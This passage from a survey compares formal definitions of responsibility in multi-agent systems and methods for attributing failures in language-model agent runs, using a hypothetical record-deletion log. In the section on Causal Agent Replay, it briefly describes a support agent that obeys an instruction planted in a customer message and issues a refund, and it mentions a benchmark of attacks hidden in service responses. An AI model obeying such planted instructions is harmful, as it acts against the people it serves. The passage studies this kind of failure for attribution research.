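| Waters in the morning | May or may not rain | Plant watered at least once | Active |
| Waters in the morning | Certain to rain | Plant watered at least once | None, because the outcome was inevitable |
| Never waters | Could have rained, but did not | Plant never watered | Passive |
| Waters in the morning only | Rains in the evening only | Plant watered twice, when once was right | Passive |

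In the last row, the robot helps to overwater the plant by pouring water on it, but it counts as only letting the overwatering happen, because the rain might not have come.

### Letting something happen without an excuse

The robot in the last row has an excuse, since it could not know that rain would fall. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of passive responsibility, which they called "inexcusable" in 2024 and "strong" in 2025. An agent bears it for an outcome φ if a strategy that would have prevented φ also dominates the one the agent used. Here, one strategy dominates another if it avoids φ against every environment strategy against which the other does.

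A robot that waters the plant both morning and evening has no excuse if it also rains in the morning, because its strategy never gives the plant exactly one watering, while never watering sometimes does. A robot that waters only in the morning keeps its excuse, because in dry weather its strategy would have given the plant exactly one watering and never watering would have given it none.

If the weather does not depend on what this robot does, waiting and then watering in the evening only if the morning was dry is a better strategy than watering in the morning. It succeeds whenever morning watering does, and in some other cases too. But the definition also allows weather that stays dry if the robot waters in the morning and rains twice if it does not. Against that weather, only morning watering works. No temporal formula E can exclude this pattern while leaving both kinds of day possible,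 because E restricts single runs and the pattern shows only when one compares runs. Real weather does not react to watering, but the problem matters when the environment consists of other software agents, which may well react to what an agent does.

### Before and after

An agent can also consider responsibility when choosing what to do. It anticipates passive responsibility if some possible environment strategy would make it passively responsible. Attribution happens afterwards, once the outcome is known. For active responsibility, anticipation and attribution are the same, because the definition already covers everything the environment might do.

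De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent avoids anticipating passive responsibility for φ exactly when its strategy dominates every alternative for avoiding φ. Such strategies rarely exist, so the agent often cannot avoid the risk of passive responsibility. An agent avoids anticipating inexcusable responsibility exactly when its strategy is "best-effort", meaning that no alternative does at least as well against every environment strategy and better against some. Best-effort strategies always exist, so De Giacomo and colleagues reasonably conclude that an agent should use inexcusable responsibility, not passive responsibility, when choosing what to do.

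### The agents in the log

We apply the definitions to the deletion log one agent at a time, treating the other agents as its environment. We first assume that the others would have taken the same actions whatever that agent did.

| Agent | BASE | PREEMPTION |
|---|---|---|
| Operations agent | Passive | Neither |
| Cleanup agent | Neither | Neither |
| Backup agent | Passive | Passive |

In BASE, the operations agent's deletion does not force the loss, because a snapshot could have saved the records. The backup agent's inaction does not force it either, because the operations agent could have chosen not to delete them. Each agent could have prevented the loss, so both are passively responsible. Neither has an excuse, since never deleting dominates deleting and taking a snapshot dominates not taking one. Dominance does not depend on an agent's duties or on how burdensome an action is, so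 every other agent with permission to take a snapshot has no excuse either.

In PREEMPTION, the operations agent destroyed the records but is not actively responsible, and it is not passively responsible either, because the cleanup agent would have deleted them anyway. Yet the agent that did nothing bears some responsibility. Making and letting happen, as defined here, are therefore not the same distinction as doing and allowing.

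The result changes if we judge the agents from a later step, as the version in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance) allows. By step 1 it is too late for a snapshot, so the operations agent's deletion forces the loss whatever the cleanup agent does. This makes the operations agent actively responsible in both BASE and PREEMPTION. The cleanup agent in PREEMPTION is not actively responsible, because the loss is already inevitable at step 2. The backup agent forced nothing at step 0.

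These verdicts match doing and allowing, but only because of the order of moves. Suppose that, instead of taking a snapshot beforehand, the backup agent could have restored the records just before the audit. The deletion would then not force the loss, but the failure to restore would. The backup agent would count as making the loss happen and the operations agent as letting it happen. Starting later identifies the agent that removed the last way to avoid the outcome, even though that agent may have done nothing.

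### A log shows moves, not strategies

So far we have assumed that we know what the other agents would have done. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that a history shows the environment's moves but not the strategy behind them, and usually many strategies would have produced the same moves. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) concedes that knowing every agent's strategy is a very strong requirement, particularly when some agents are human, though it is not a problem in a simulation.

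De Giacomo and colleagues' solution is to consider every environment strategy that fits the log. An agent is passively responsible on a history if it would be passively responsible against at least one of these strategies. They express the fit as a temporal formula, which requires the environment to repeat its logged responses as long as the agent repeats its logged moves. The formula does not restrict the environment's responses once the agent does something else.

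In PREEMPTION, the cleanup agent may delete at step 2 every night, or only when it sees the operations agent delete. Both strategies fit the log. If the cleanup agent follows the second, the operations agent could have saved the records by not deleting, so it is passively responsible after all, and without excuse. The cleanup agent is still not responsible, because the other two agents had already acted.

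The method can count an agent as passively responsible on slight grounds. Suppose the agent that answers customers' email sent a reply at step 0. The log also fits a strategy in which the operations agent deletes only after seeing such a reply, so the email agent is passively responsible too. It has an excuse under the definition, because the operations agent might equally have deleted only if no reply came. The inexcusable kind of passive responsibility is therefore much more useful here, although it still treats the operations agent and the backup agent alike.

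Better information can also make the verdict worse. If a configuration file shows that the cleanup agent deletes on a timer, the investigator can add this to E as X X B. This leaves only the strategies on which the cleanup agent deletes anyway, so the operations agent is again not held responsible.

De Giacomo and colleagues offer a shortcut for checking inexcusable responsibility on a log that tests whether the agent's strategy is best-effort against only the environment strategies that fit the log. This shortcut does not match their definition. Against all of those strategies, the agent's actual behaviour reproduces the log, including the bad outcome. Any alternative that avoids the outcome against even one of them therefore counts as better, so no agent would keep its excuse, including the email agent and the robot that watered its plant once before the rain. The definition instead compares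 strategies against everything the environment might have done, which is the right comparison because an excuse depends on what the agent could know beforehand.

### How hard are the checks?

The difficulty depends on which part of the problem grows. A problem in PSPACE needs memory that grows polynomially with its size. One in 2EXPTIME may need time that grows doubly exponentially, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

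| What one checks | As the outcome formula grows | As the environment formula E grows |
|---|---|---|
| Active responsibility | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Passive responsibility, before or after | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Inexcusable responsibility, before | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

De Giacomo and colleagues also report 2EXPTIME for inexcusable responsibility after the fact, but they derive it from the shortcut. The environment formula can add a lot of running time because the algorithm has to work out which moves let the environment keep satisfying E, and this takes an automaton that may be doubly exponential in size. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the agent's strategy and the length of the log. A log with thousands of entries therefore slows the algorithm much less than a complicated description of what the other agents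 might do.

### Power over outcomes

De Giacomo and colleagues can reply that they aim to define only causal responsibility, not the moral distinction. Their definitions measure an agent's power, meaning what its choice guaranteed and what it could have prevented. On this reading, the verdicts in BASE are correct, because the operations agent and the backup agent could each have saved the records alone, but neither could have ensured their loss alone. An agent planning what to do needs this kind of information more than a theory of doing and allowing.

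The defence works less well for PREEMPTION because De Giacomo and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary for moral and legal responsibility. If active and passive responsibility were the only forms of causal responsibility, an agent could deliberately destroy the records and escape moral responsibility because another agent was about to do the same. Avoiding this result requires either dropping the claim that causal responsibility is necessary or adding another form of it.

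*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) adds contributive responsibility, an idea adapted from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, to cover cases like the following. Three men push a car off a cliff, though two would have been enough, so no man forced the outcome alone and none could have prevented it by stopping. An agent is contributively responsible if it belongs to a group whose actions guarantee the outcome whatever everyone else does, but would not guarantee it without that agent. This definition is close to the NESS test.

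Parker and colleagues prove that every outcome was either inevitable or has at least one contributively responsible agent:

1. If we hold everyone's actions fixed, the outcome is certain.
2. If we hold nobody's actions fixed, it is not certain, because it was avoidable.
3. Release the agents one at a time. At some point the outcome stops being certain.
4. The agent just released is contributively responsible.

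In PREEMPTION, the operations agent and the backup agent are both contributively responsible, so the case no longer threatens the claim of necessity. But the cleanup agent is also contributively responsible, for the same reason that its command is a cause under the NESS test.

Parker and colleagues use plans, which are fixed sequences of actions, instead of strategies. A log records the whole plan, so attribution doesn't depend on strategies the log leaves out, but a plan cannot represent an agent that reacts to others. The checks are also easier to compute. Attributing passive responsibility is NP-complete, and attributing contributive responsibility is in Σ₂ᵖ because it may require searching through many groups.

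Parker and colleagues are mainly interested in coordination. Suppose several agents share a goal but cannot communicate, and each picks a plan that could never make that agent passively responsible for missing the goal. Parker and colleagues prove that the group will then reach the goal if it is reachable. If the three agents in the log all wanted to keep the records, the operations and cleanup agents would not delete them, the backup agent would take a snapshot, and the records would survive. The theorem does not apply when some agent has no such plan.

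### Causing an outcome and being able to prevent it

Karimian and colleagues distinguish causing an outcome from being able to prevent it. In their example, the outcome is a murder attempt. Two killers each put half a lethal dose into a drink. A waiter serves it, but if the waiter hadn't, one of the killers would have. A guard could have stepped in but does not.

| | Caused the attempt | Could have prevented it, given the others' strategies |
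|---|---|---|
| The two killers together | Yes | Yes |
| The waiter | Yes | No |
| The guard | No | Yes |

The waiter and the guard show that neither property implies the other. The operations agent in PREEMPTION is in the waiter's position, and the backup agent is in the guard's. In BASE, the operations agent caused the loss and could have prevented it, while the backup agent could have prevented the loss but did not cause it.

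With both properties, we can tell the two agents apart in BASE and PREEMPTION. The difference comes from causation, because Karimian and colleagues stipulate that waiting is never a cause. This is much like treating production as doing and inaction as every agent's default. It has the same weakness with cases such as the man who suffocates a woman by staying seated on her chest.

Karimian and colleagues also define combined responsibility, which requires both properties. The waiter lacks it, which they consider fitting for an innocent bystander. But the waiter is innocent because of not knowing about the poison, while the verdict depends on the killer's readiness to serve the drink, so a waiter who knew would get the same verdict. For the same reason, no agent in PREEMPTION has combined responsibility for the loss.

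### Putting numbers on it

Mu and Oren (2024), in *Measuring Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems*, assign degrees to Parker and colleagues' three notions of responsibility. They use a probabilistic form of alternating-time temporal logic, which can express what a group of agents can enforce. The degree of active responsibility is the share of all runs with the outcome in which the agent acts as it actually did. It is 0 if the outcome was unavoidable.

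They measure this share by counting runs, by adding up their probabilities, or by entropy, which reflects how quickly the number of suitable runs grows with their length. Entropy helps with long runs, where probabilities often approach 0 or 1. In one of their examples, two agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. As the run gets longer, the probability that their choices always match tends to 0. So does the probability that their choices never match for 100 rounds in a row, although this is far easier to achieve. Entropy reflects this difference in difficulty, at about 1 bit per round for the first goal and 1.99 for the second, out of a possible 2.

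However, an agent can have a high share without having any influence on the outcome. In another example, the outcome occurs exactly when the second agent cooperates, and the first agent has no effect on that choice. If the first agent defects, its degree of active responsibility is still 1/2 by counting, or 1/4 by probability if each agent defects a quarter of the time. These numbers are the share of runs with that outcome in which the first agent defects.

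The same problem appears in BASE. Three of the eight combinations of S, A and B lead to a loss. The backup agent takes no snapshot in any of them, the operations agent deletes in two, and the cleanup agent does nothing in one. Counting these cases gives the agents degrees of active responsibility of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, respectively. The backup agent therefore scores higher than the agent that deleted the records, and the cleanup agent scores 1/3 even though it did nothing.

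## How are causes established in runs of language-model agents?

The storage system in the deletion log has equations because somebody knows how it handles a second deletion. Nobody can write one for a language-model agent, because its next command depends on everything it has read so far and usually also on chance. To find out what the cleanup agent would have done if the operations agent had not acted, an investigator can guess from the log or run an executed counterfactual, which means restoring the system to an earlier point, changing one thing and letting the agents run again.

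### Reading the log

In most work on agent failures, a person or a language model, called a judge, reads the finished log and picks the step where the run went wrong. The best-known benchmark for such judges, Who&When, defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success, but its answers come from experts who read the logs. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reports that the best judges found the right step only about 14% of the time.

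Some judges reason about the counterfactual explicitly. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a model assesses, without rerunning anything, whether a minimal repair to each suspect step would have prevented the failure. In PREEMPTION, such a judge would have to guess whether the cleanup agent deletes on a timer or only after seeing what the operations agent did.

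Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, made their labels by intervention instead. They replayed a successful run exactly up to some step, injected an error there and let the run continue. This gave 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step. According to *ReCast* (2026), the injected errors are of 18 kinds, such as faulty planning or verification, and Liu, Xi and colleagues kept an injection only if it turned success into failure. Each label therefore identifies a but-for cause, unless the rerun would have failed by chance even without the error. The benchmark cannot test a judge on cases like PREEMPTION or OVERDETERMINATION, because if another deletion had already been about to happen, the original run would have failed and could not have been a starting point.

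Injected errors can also be too easy to spot. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that judges each step from its reasoning alone. It found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps in two of the benchmark's agent systems. In one of these systems, the agent's recorded reasoning also stops right after the injected error. The labels for that system were correct, but judges trained on them learned to detect where the reasoning ended. These judges scored at least 99.7%, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error.

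In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked judges' verdicts against reruns. They restarted a coding agent from many points in its own failed runs and estimated the probability *V* that it would still succeed from each point. The drop at step *t* is *V* after step *t* − 1 minus *V* after step *t*. In a failed run *V* ends at 0, so the drops add up to the probability of success at the start and divide the failure among the steps.

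Four judges, including GPT-6 Astra, labelled 47 failed runs. At 66% of the labelled steps, the agent's chance of success did not drop. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers picked the step with the largest drop. The two GPT-6 judges also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

Part of the problem is that there was often no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, and in simulations even the full rerun procedure identified the exact step of the largest drop only 28% of the time. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* likewise objects that benchmarks assume one root cause where several attributions are plausible. But a gradual decline doesn't justify labeling a step where the chance of success didn't fall. Some of the steps labeled this way may have had small drops that the reruns missed, since Shen and colleagues often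 used only 16 reruns on each side of a label. Even so, restarting at a judge's label lowered the expected success rate by 0.03 to 0.08, while restarting at a point chosen from the reruns raised it from 0.44 to 0.57.

### Replacing a step

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, test each step of a failed run, apart from the last, as follows:

1. A language model reads the step, its context and feedback on the failure, and proposes three corrections that change as little as possible.
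2. The method puts one correction in place of the step, keeps everything before it and recomputes everything after it.
3. The step scores 1 if at least one of the three corrections leads to success, and 0 otherwise.

Writing τ[*i* ← *s*′] for the run recomputed with *s*′ in place of step *i*, the causal responsibility score is

CRS(*i*) = max over *k* = 1, 2, 3 of [1 if τ[*i* ← *s*′ₖ] succeeds, 0 if it fails].

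This is a but-for test in which one helpful alternative is enough to establish a cause, as in the Halpern-Pearl definitions. But the method tests only the three alternatives that the model proposes, so it can miss a cause if all three are poor.

The method actually recomputes the outcome only where a program can do so. For programming tasks, the corrected code runs against tests. For web research, another model predicts whether the corrected run would have succeeded, so the result is again a guess. The paper lists the mathematics problems under prediction in the main text but under execution in an appendix.

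| Tasks | Failed runs | Repaired | How the researchers checked the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | Unclear |
| Programming | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | Execution |
| Hard web questions | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | Prediction |
| Medical browsing | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | Prediction |

Altogether, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. Execution confirmed between 36% and 67% of these repairs, depending on how one counts the mathematics problems. For each of the two web benchmarks, Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 predicted repairs by hand and found that about 91% and 86% were correct.

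The model that proposes corrections is also given the right answer and instructed not to use it directly. Withholding the answer lowered the repair rate on the hard web questions by 21 percentage points, from only 21.9%. On mathematics and programming, withholding it made no difference or helped slightly. A corrector that knows the answer can often insert it at a late step unrelated to the original mistake, so a score of 1 shows only that the run could have been rescued at that step, not that the step caused the failure.

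### Repair or luck

An agent that chooses its later actions again after a step is corrected may succeed by luck. Suppose it has a 20% chance of recovering from a given step, whatever is changed there. If one success in three tries is enough to count the step as a cause, an irrelevant step will be counted as one about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how unstable agent runs are. They collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems and reran the tasks from the beginning, with the language model's randomness setting at zero. The same failure recurred only 68% of the time. When they replayed the recorded results up to a chosen point and ran only the rest live, the rate rose to 81%.

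Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, compare replacement actions with a control, much as medical trials use a placebo group. They restore a simulated office system to its state before a chosen step, then let the agent continue five times with a replacement action and five times with its original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates. On 62 failures from which agents rarely recovered unaided, the best of 13 models proposed replacements that raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, although the differences between models were not statistically reliable. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an effective repair need not be at the earliest cause.

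### Asking the agent to decide again

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, returns the agent to its situation at a given step and has it choose again many times, with the same model and instructions, so nobody has to propose a better action. The effect of the step is the difference between how often the bad outcome occurs in these reruns and what happened in the original run.

In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Changing the confirmation would not affect the refund, which has already been issued. The refund depends on the decision the agent makes before it calls the refund tool.

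Rerunning a step also reruns everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can seem important because the later decision that matters is also made again. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero and calls it the point of commitment. Rerunning later steps no longer rescues the run.

Measuring the effects of single steps can still count the same effect twice when two steps interact. Suppose an outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. If we hold either step at its actual, bad value, the other looks fully responsible, so their effects add up to about 2. Shah therefore divides the total effect between the steps by their Shapley values, calculated by fixing steps at their actual values one at a time and leaving the rest to chance.

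Shah tested the method on two synthetic models with known answers. In one, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the rule identified that step. In the other, two steps had to fail together, and their Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45, while a third, irrelevant step scored about 0. The three values summed to 0.909, close to the exact value of 0.91. These tests show that the calculations work on very small problems, but not how the method performs on long runs of real agents.

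A third synthetic model, from Mahale's *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), gives a less favorable result. The model is a chain of four steps. Step 1 retrieves information, step 3 is a tool call that copies it nine times in ten, and the outcome depends equally on both. Steps 0 and 2 do nothing. Rerunning from step 0 has exactly the same average effect as rerunning from step 1, because both repeat the retrieval. Shah's rule picked the tool call in all 60 test runs, although the method was meant to avoid blaming the step that executes a decision. Mahale is more lenient, interpreting the rule as a test for something else, the point at which the outcome became inevitable.

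Mahale instead changes one step and reuses the original random draws for all later steps. Beckers's rule of keeping chance results wherever their inputs stay the same has a similar purpose. With the draws reused, the idle steps have an effect of exactly zero, and the retrieval has the largest effect in 52 of the 60 runs. But an effect of zero does not prove that a step was idle. In about one run in ten, the retrieval also has zero effect because its two routes to the outcome cancel. The effect is also zero wherever the agent would always make the same choice, even if much depends on that choice, because choosing again changes nothing.

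### Does the restored run match the real one?

All of these methods assume that the investigator can restore the system to an earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should measure how reliably this can be done. They propose that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history should restore the system to a point partway through the run, change only what the agent sees, and let it continue. They also propose reporting how often a restored run with nothing changed agrees with the original, which they call a replay certificate. A method tested this way on representative cases could then be used without rerunning every case.

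Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a collection of attacks on agents in which 84.9% of the resulting unsafe actions came from attacks hidden in the responses of online services. But the designers had put the attack there in 84.6% of the task pairs that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify, so the first figure can't be read as a finding about agents.

Suppose the operations agent deleted the records after a colleague's message wrongly listed them as expired. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's four kinds of change would test whether the message was to blame:

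- **Healed history:** correct the message.
- **Provenance swap:** keep the words but attribute them to another sender.
- **Placebo:** replace the message with a neutral one of the same length.
- **Counterfactual injection:** insert the false message into a run that did not contain it.

All four leave the rest of the system unchanged, which is a problem if the error has already affected it. For example, if we tell the cleanup agent that the records are safe when they are already gone, we put it in a situation that could never have arisen.

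What an investigator must show about restored copies of a run depends on the claim. To claim what would have happened in that particular run, the investigator must show that the copies reproduce it exactly. If the claim is only about how often something happens, the restored runs need only have the same distribution of results as the original system.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether exact agreement is easy to get, using 24 saved states from a simulated benchmark whose tools fail at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model could introduce variation. They restored five copies of each state, confirmed by a digital fingerprint that the copies were identical to the original, and ran them.

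| Comparison | States that differed, 5% tool failures | States that differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| The five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same, with the random stream also restored | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by replaying the run so far, with the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

A computer draws its "random" numbers from a fixed sequence, which is determined by a starting number called a seed. The live run was already partway through its sequence, but the saved state did not include that position, so every restored copy started again from the beginning. The copies therefore had the same tool failures as one another, and often different ones from the live run. Once the researchers saved and restored the position too, every copy matched the live run.

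The same thing could happen in the deletion log if the storage system carries out only nine in ten commands. Suppose the operations agent's command succeeded in the original run, but the random sequence used in the restored copies starts with a number that makes it fail. The command would then fail in all five restored copies, and the investigator might conclude from this agreement that the cleanup agent destroyed the records. Comparing the copies with the original run would reveal the mistake.

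The test has limits, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge. It covers only their own method of saving states, and the final result of the task never differed because the program retried failed calls until they worked. Nobody has measured how much such discrepancies affect agents that run on language models. But the test shows that agreement among copies is no evidence of agreement with the original. Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on another company's servers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, none of four comparable replies matched, while a model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34.

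Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no earlier method that reports such a certificate. Two of the October studies partly provide one. Canale and Soulis replay each run from the start and require every tool response to match the record byte for byte. Shen and colleagues make a similar comparison but ignore details such as timestamps. They discarded about a quarter of the runs because they did not match. Both checks cover the run only up to the restored point. This limit matters less for Canale and Soulis because their simulated office contains no chance events.

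### Two deletions

Even with a perfect rerun of the deletion log, a method that changes one step at a time fails in the same way as the but-for test: it identifies neither agent as a cause in PREEMPTION and OVERDETERMINATION. The table assumes that "correcting" a deletion means not deleting. It also assumes, unless stated otherwise, that each agent would act with probability ½ if it chose again, independently of the others.

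| Method | PREEMPTION | OVERDETERMINATION |
|---|---|---|
| CausalFlow's score | Neither deletion | Neither deletion |
| Shah's point of commitment | Operations agent | Whichever deletion comes first in the log |
| The same, if the cleanup agent always deletes | Neither deletion | Neither deletion |
| Shah's Shapley values | 1/12 for each deletion | 1/12 for each deletion |
| Replaying pairs of changes | Both deletions together | Both deletions together |

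Shah's rule gets PREEMPTION right in the second row because letting the operations agent choose again also lets the cleanup agent choose again. The probability of loss then falls from 1 to ¾, but it stays at 1 if only the cleanup agent chooses again. This advantage disappears if the cleanup agent runs on a timer. In OVERDETERMINATION, the two commands take effect at the same time, but the method requires the steps to be ordered, so the agent that happens to come first gets the blame.

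The Shapley values show that both deletions contributed in OVERDETERMINATION, but like the Shapley shares calculated earlier, they cannot distinguish between the agents in PREEMPTION.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* for failures with several faults. It replays a run with single events changed, then with pairs changed, and reports every smallest set of changes that restores success. When either of two faults was enough to cause the failure, both must be changed, but when the failure needed both faults, changing either one is enough. Scoring each event separately can obscure this difference. In 90 small simulated workflows, the method found every set of repairs with an average of 25 replays, compared with 56 for an exhaustive search. Changing only single events missed every case in which both faults needed repair.

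For OVERDETERMINATION, this method identifies the pair of deletions as the cause, in agreement with Halpern's modified definition. For PREEMPTION, it identifies the same pair if it treats the commands as independent, but it does not test them as a pair if its map of the system shows that one influenced the other. The map also has to be nearly complete. Hiding 10% of its connections reduced the share of cases with exactly the right answer from 100% to 55%.

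To single out the operations agent, an investigator would have to hold HB at 0, as the modified definition does. In a rerun, that means stopping the operations agent's command and making the storage system ignore the cleanup agent's command. Mahale also calculates a direct effect by fixing all later actions, but fixing the cleanup agent's command is not enough, because the storage system would still carry it out. Urbaniak and colleagues hold such intermediate facts fixed, but in a causal model that somebody has already written.

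Even a rerun may depend on such a model. Investigators won't delete a customer's records again to test a cause, and Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools because real ones have side effects. Whoever writes a simulated storage system has to decide what a second deletion does, which amounts to writing the equation HB = B ∧ ¬HA.

### The missing snapshot

When an agent fails to act, the log may contain no step to change. If the backup agent made no call at step 0, CausalFlow has no step to correct and Shah's method has no decision to repeat. Li and colleagues' method also works only with events that occurred.

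Suppose instead that the backup agent spent step 0 checking disk space. CausalFlow's model might replace the check with a snapshot, and the step would score 1. But if the email agent had permission to take a snapshot, the model might also replace that agent's reply to a customer with one, and that step would score 1 too. The scores therefore don't show which omissions count, and we would still need to list what each agent could have done. The instruction to change as little as possible would discourage both replacements equally.

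Letting the agent choose again works better for the email agent. It would almost certainly write another reply, so the test would find that its step had no effect on the loss. But the test would also find no effect for a backup agent that never takes snapshots, even if taking them was clearly its duty. As with the man who always neglects his dog, the more reliable the neglect, the less the test can detect it. Mahale advises reporting how often the action changed when the agent chose again, so that readers don't mistake an agent that never varies for one that made no difference.

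Pakhomov and Nijkamp's injected histories can help explain why an agent did not act. An investigator could insert a reminder before step 0 and see whether the backup agent then takes a snapshot. That would show whether the missing reminder explains the agent's inaction, but whether the inaction caused the loss still depends on what a snapshot would have done.

### Failure scores and doing harm

These methods score a run by whether the task succeeded. In BASE, either correcting the deletion or adding a snapshot saves the records, so both steps would score 1 in CausalFlow if the backup agent had a step to correct. The score does not distinguish the operations agent, which destroyed the records, from the backup agent, which let it happen.

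Shah's Shapley values rank the agents in the wrong order for anyone who wants to know who did the harm. Under the same assumption as before, the shares in BASE are 10/24 for the backup agent, 7/24 for the operations agent and −2/24 for the cleanup agent, whose share is negative because it held back. The backup agent's missing snapshot ranks first because a snapshot prevents the loss whatever the other agents do.

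Shah lets the user choose what to score, so an investigator could score whether the operations agent's command removed the records (HA) instead of whether the records were lost. The operations agent's share would then be ½ in both BASE and PREEMPTION, and the other two agents' shares would be 0. But the rerun would have to record which command removed the records, and the investigator would have to decide beforehand that removing records counts as doing harm and failing to copy them does not.
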